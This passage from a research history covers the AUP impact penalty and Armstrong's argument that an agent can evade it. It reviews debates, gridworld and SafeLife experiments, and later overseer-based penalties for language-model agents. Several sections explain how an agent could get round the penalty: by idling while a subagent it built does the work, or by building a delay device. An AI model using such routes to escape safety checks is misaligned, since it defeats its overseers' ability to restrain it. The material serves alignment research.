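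Turner credited Ofer, another participant in these discussions, with first raising the issue. A comment on the 2018 post describes a similar trick, in which an agent that could seize control in 100 turns first builds a device that will delay it by one turn unless it idles at some point. The agent can then seize control just as soon if it idles for a turn as if it never idles.

Another reader suggested comparing A's actions with a random action instead of the no-op, so that A could not avoid the penalty by idling. Turner worried that A might predict the random action and seek out states where that action was nearly the best one. One reply was to use the average result of a random policy, which would leave A nothing to predict. The reader who had suggested the random action suspected that A could get around this too.

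### Why Turner still expected a fix

Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's broader claim that an agent can undermine AUP by restricting its own future actions, but said he would be surprised if this problem made AUP unworkable. People had often called a flaw fatal, and each time he had found a way to change the design. He also thought it was a simple and natural aim to pursue a goal without becoming more able to pursue it, and that power can be measured in many ways, at least one of which might work.

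Turner appealed to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success from the number of past successes and failures. Armstrong responded with the same kind of argument, saying that people kept proposing impact measures and he kept finding ways to break them. The rule doesn't settle the matter, because Turner can count the past repairs as successes while Armstrong counts the past attacks.

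The problem with inaction had survived all of Turner's other improvements, and he accepted this as weak evidence that it was harder than the rest. Armstrong had found AUP unusually hard to break and was surprised that its limit on losing power held up. He hoped that AUP could work for superintelligent agents but expected that it would not. Turner later told another commenter that self-restriction was somewhat more likely than not to have no clean solution, though he had not yet thought about it very hard. He also said that he did not consider equation 5 safe for an advanced AI.

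### Krakovna's and Shah's objections

Krakovna objected to the redesign even without subagents. The task reward and the penalty now directly oppose each other, so she expected the agent either to do nothing or to maximise R0, depending on λ. She proposed a test in which an agent could only put a strawberry on a plate, put it there and also take over the world, or do nothing. Turner would need to show that his agent chose the first option, rather than switching between the other two as λ changed.

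She also argued that the new penalty can't prevent side effects, even in principle. A penalty on the loss of random auxiliary rewards gives an agent some reason to leave a vase intact, but breaking a vase that has nothing to do with R0 doesn't change the new penalty. The same is true of much larger harms. Krakovna imagined an AI that earns reward by designing new viruses. The penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, which would make it better at its task, but not from letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic.

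Turner answered that he was addressing power-seeking by superintelligent agents. Such an agent would know that breaking vases could get it into trouble, so it would avoid breaking them as long as people had power over it. This reply doesn't answer the virus example, in which a single accident could kill the people who were supposed to correct the AI. Turner agreed that the own-reward penalty was unsuitable for ordinary side-effect problems.

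Rohin Shah, who reviewed Turner's posts for the Alignment Newsletter in March 2020, agreed with Armstrong that AUP measures a proxy for power that fails when an agent works against it. But he doubted that removing the auxiliary rewards would help. In Turner's theory, an event has an impact on an agent when it changes how much reward the agent expects. A perfect planner in a predictable world already expects all the reward its plan will bring, so its expectations never change. Auxiliary rewards avoid this problem because the agent is not following the best plan for them. Without them, the penalty has to use a deliberately uninformed comparison, such as what the agent could expect after idling, which fails to make use of what the agent knows.

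Shah thought the new penalty amounted to telling an agent to optimise R0 but not in the long term. He preferred simpler methods with a similar effect, such as having the agent settle for a good enough result. He also asked what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner compared the idea to telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah replied that this works only because people have a rough idea of what capacity is, and even then he was unsure whether repairing machines or finding better steel would count as increasing it. Turner called these good questions but did not resolve them. He later told Krakovna that Shah and others had given good arguments against his equations, although he still suspected a better version existed.

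### Turner's credences

Turner ended his sequence on 28 February 2020 with a list of probabilities for his main claims. They included:

| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| A simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe exists | 25% |
| For superhuman agents, penalising gains in the agent's own attainable utility is better than penalising gains in others | 65% |
| Some version of AUP solves side-effect problems for a very wide range of real tasks, for agents below human level | 65% |
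| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| If the conjecture is true, penalising power in the intuitive sense prevents catastrophe | 85% |

The last two figures together imply about a 60% probability that the conjecture is true and that penalising power, in the intuitive sense, would prevent catastrophe. Turner was much less confident that a simple formula could achieve this. About a year later he reversed his view on the second claim, saying that penalising average gains across many rewards created more sensible incentives than penalising gains in the agent's own reward.

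## What was tested, and why researchers left impact measures

Researchers tested Turner's own-reward penalty on little beyond the off-switch check. The larger experiments used the earlier kind of AUP, whose auxiliary rewards are unrelated to the agent's task. They showed that the penalty can make simple agents more careful, but they are little evidence for or against Armstrong's argument because none of the agents had a realistic way to build a subagent.

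### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues first tested AUP in five tiny levels. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and a level lasted at most 20 turns. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square or, in one level, for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Each level had one side effect that the reward ignored. If that side effect occurred, the researchers deducted 2 from the agent's score, but the agent did not see the deduction.

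Three levels tested whether the agent would do harm by getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bumping into a pacing person or disabling its off-switch. The other two tested whether the penalty itself created bad incentives. One tested for offsetting after the vase rescue, and the other tested whether the agent would stop a pallet on its way to a person.

AUP used 30 random auxiliary rewards. One AUP agent learned by trial and error over 6,000 attempts. The other penalised agents planned nine turns ahead with a perfect model of the level.

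| Agent | Levels failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| AUP, planning ahead | None |
| AUP, trial and error | Off-switch |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Off-switch |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Vase |
| Relative reachability | Off-switch, vase |

The full version of AUP was the only one to pass every level. But Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would pass too if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The result therefore supports those two design choices more than it supports measuring attainable utility.

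They also found that five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate. If an agent's abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number of rewards before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

### SafeLife

A harder test was SafeLife, a set of game levels introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019). The levels follow Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the grid and earns reward for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green patterns earn it nothing and are easy to disrupt. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

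A SafeLife level has billions of possible states, too many for the method used in the gridworlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) instead had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. They trained a second network for a million steps to maximise that reward and used its Q-values in the penalty. The agent then trained on its actual task for 3.9 million steps while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

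The main comparison was with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. Another PPO agent received a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state.

| Task | AUP's reward against PPO's | AUP's side effects against PPO's | Simple penalty against AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells (easy) | Higher | 28% | Less reward, also few side effects |
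| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty had an advantage in the first three tasks because little changed there unless the agent changed it. Penalising every change therefore came close to penalising the side-effect score. In the fourth task, the yellow cells kept altering the level, and the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically. AUP coped with these changes, which makes this its most impressive result.

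The results were uneven, though. In a separate series of runs on the easiest task, AUP with the same default settings caused just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28% in the main experiment. The researchers tested each agent on the levels it had trained on, usually a set of eight, and AUP's performance seemed to depend on which levels the generator produced. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave disappointing results, although adding more had helped in the gridworlds, and the researchers could not explain the difference. When they raised the penalty weight well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

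The gridworld agents had no action that could create a second agent. The SafeLife agent could create or destroy single living cells next to it, and the Game of Life can carry out any computation on an infinite grid, so a subagent made of cells is conceivable. But the levels were finite, the tasks gave the agent no obvious reason to assemble a subagent, and Turner and colleagues did not report one. Wainwright and Eckersley hoped that SafeLife would also be used to study several agents playing together, but left that to future work.

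The SafeLife penalty also compared each action with a single idle turn, without the inaction rollouts that the planning agents used in the gridworlds. In Armstrong's analysis, this form of AUP gives a subagent the most freedom.

### The subagent gridworlds

In 2020 Turner suggested implementing the gridworlds from Armstrong's posts as a good project for someone new to AI safety. He said he would have done it himself, but he had to write code by dictation. Krakovna told him she believed Armstrong was implementing them.

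No one seems to have published results from a test of the argument. Armstrong presents none of the five posts in his sequence as an experiment, and Naiff and Goel cited no test when they restated the argument in their 2023 review.

An experiment could have measured how much penalty an agent incurs while assembling a subagent piece by piece, with 30 auxiliary rewards instead of one. Armstrong never estimated this. An experiment could also have shown whether a learning agent would find the trick at all. SA has to react differently depending on which reward A is pursuing, and a trial-and-error learner might never find such a design. No experiment could have overturned Armstrong's general proof, which follows from its assumptions.

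The closest worked example involves a stop button rather than AUP. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent that makes cars can build a second assembly line run by a subagent. One kind of subagent stops when the main agent sends it a signal, and the other keeps making petrol cars regardless. One version of the main agent was indifferent to whether it built the unstoppable kind. A modified version avoided building it but gained a weak incentive to lobby.

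A follow-up, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), predicted that when resources are limited and the future is uncertain, penalties that preserve an agent's flexibility would lead it to build only subagents it could easily stop or redirect. This prediction fits Armstrong's result for penalties on lost power but doesn't address gains in power.

### Doubts before Armstrong's sequence

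Some researchers doubted impact measures before Armstrong wrote his sequence. In April 2019 the Long Term Future Fund (2019), a charitable fund, recommended a $30,000 grant for Turner's research. Oliver Habryka, who explained the decision, praised the way Turner worked but thought impact measures were "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of AI alignment. Several researchers he had spoken to agreed. Others were excited about the work, and Habryka said he would probably not have recommended the grant without their endorsement.

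Turner responded by asking online for the best reasons to be pessimistic. One person replied that separating impact from the rest of alignment doesn't make the problem smaller. Telling an AI to pursue a goal while keeping a penalty low works only if the designers have specified both correctly.

Others argued that running any important computer program gives off heat, which shifts air molecules and eventually changes the weather. Running the program also changes when people do things, and so whom they meet and which children they have. An impact measure has to ignore nearly all of these effects. But if it ignores every unpredictable effect, an agent might cause such effects on purpose. And if designers have to teach the AI which differences matter to people, they may as well teach it human values directly.

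Another reply questioned how useful AUP would be even if it worked. AUP is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every harm. An AI that was safe only because of AUP might still do lesser damage while inventing a better widget, so people could justify using it only for tasks worth that damage.

One reply quoted Rohin Shah, who had written that March that it would be hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the AI useful all at once. Krakovna largely agreed on AXRP in 2021. She thought a useful measure would probably have to include some information about human preferences, perhaps by relying on concepts the AI had learned while doing tasks for people.

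All of these objections would still apply to a penalty that no subagent could evade, so they are a reason to abandon impact measures whether or not Armstrong is right.

### Why Turner and Krakovna moved on

In the same interview, Krakovna said she no longer favoured the stepwise baseline because it penalises an agent for closing a door it has opened, the problem Filan also raised with Turner. She leaned towards a version of the inaction baseline, but found that unsatisfying too, because a world in which the agent never acted becomes less relevant the longer the agent has been at work. She thought there might be no elegant answer.

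Her change of mind would have removed the easiest route for a subagent, although that was not the reason she gave. Armstrong thought that relative reachability with an inaction baseline survives his argument. But Naiff and Goel argued that relative reachability does nothing to stop an agent from gaining power through a subagent, and that a powerful enough agent could do great damage while keeping every option open for itself. They added that an agent might not need to build a subagent, since it could persuade a person to do the work.

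Turner gave up on AUP more emphatically. In 2022, in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he called it "pointless for AGI alignment", that is, for making AI with human-level general abilities do what people want. He was still pleased with the SafeLife result, but he wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. He thought he had stayed with them because they were familiar and let him keep proving theorems.

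Turner changed his view when Quintin Pope persuaded him that studying how people come to have their values might help with alignment. He then became more pessimistic about several older approaches, including AUP, even though the new idea "didn't seem to present any specific objections" to them. He suspected that he had never had much hope for the older approaches and could admit it only once he had something else to believe in.

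Someone who appears to be Krakovna replied that they had also moved on from impact measures, agreeing that these were not very useful for alignment except for clearing up confusion. This person still considered Turner's work on power-seeking valuable and mentioned recommending it to researchers at DeepMind, where Krakovna worked.

In October 2024 Turner gave another reason. He had expected advanced AI to come from robots and game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, but it had come from systems that learned language and human concepts. He found it hard to imagine a robot built on a language model understanding a request to clean a room and then smashing the vases to finish sooner, though it might still break one by accident.

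Turner also came to think that his papers on power-seeking wrongly treated reward as an agent's goal. If he is right about trained AI systems, this weakens Armstrong's argument as well as AUP. A builds SA because it searches for the plan with the highest reward after penalties. A system that training has merely made cautious might never search for such a plan.

Neither Turner nor Krakovna cited subagents as a reason for leaving impact measures. Armstrong's argument did affect the research in 2020. Turner mentioned it that year when he explained to Krakovna why he no longer trusted random auxiliary rewards for superintelligent agents. It may have contributed to his later pessimism, but he didn't say so.

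The evidence that interest declined is mostly testimony of this kind, and the publication record supports it only weakly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) reviews earlier impact measures and cites none newer than 2020. But Naiff and Goel cite a penalty from 2022 that measures changes in features of the world, so research did not end with Armstrong's sequence.

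### Penalties for language-model agents

In 2024 Turner suggested that AUP might still one day be used to make language-model agents check with their users before doing anything drastic, though he added that just asking the agents to check might be enough.

Much of the recent work relies on more specific safeguards. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one system that gives each use of a software tool only the permissions it needs, and another that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. In *RLVP* (2026), researchers rewarded agents for finishing a task and penalised them for breaking set rules, such as failing to check a condition before acting. In one test, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, although the small model they used rarely completed the task. Rules like these require designers to anticipate what might go wrong, and general impact penalties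 were meant to avoid that requirement.

Recent papers still cite AUP. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) cites it in work on agents that accept correction. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP protects the agent's own options. That paper prioritizes a constraint on harm to the recipient of the agent's care over other objectives.

Overman and Bayati adapted the AUP formula itself. They replaced the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple safety checks. The penalty for action a is

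Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a_0)|

where q_i is the score from overseer i and a_0 is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The agent picks the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own rating of the action.

Their method also sets λ automatically. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one fully harmful one.

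In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had set up to misbehave. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's reward. In both settings, violation rates stayed close to the chosen targets.

Armstrong's construction doesn't carry over directly unless the overseers' scores are themselves Q-values. An overseer could object to the act of starting SA even if A's own abilities stayed the same, but to do so it would have to recognise what SA was going to do.

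If they missed it, the old problem would return, because the default action always has a penalty of zero and A could choose it on every turn while SA did the work. Any harm SA caused would raise λ, but a higher λ restrains only A. Overman and Bayati's guarantee requires that enough caution eventually reduces harm to an acceptable level, which would not happen if SA kept causing harm while A did nothing.
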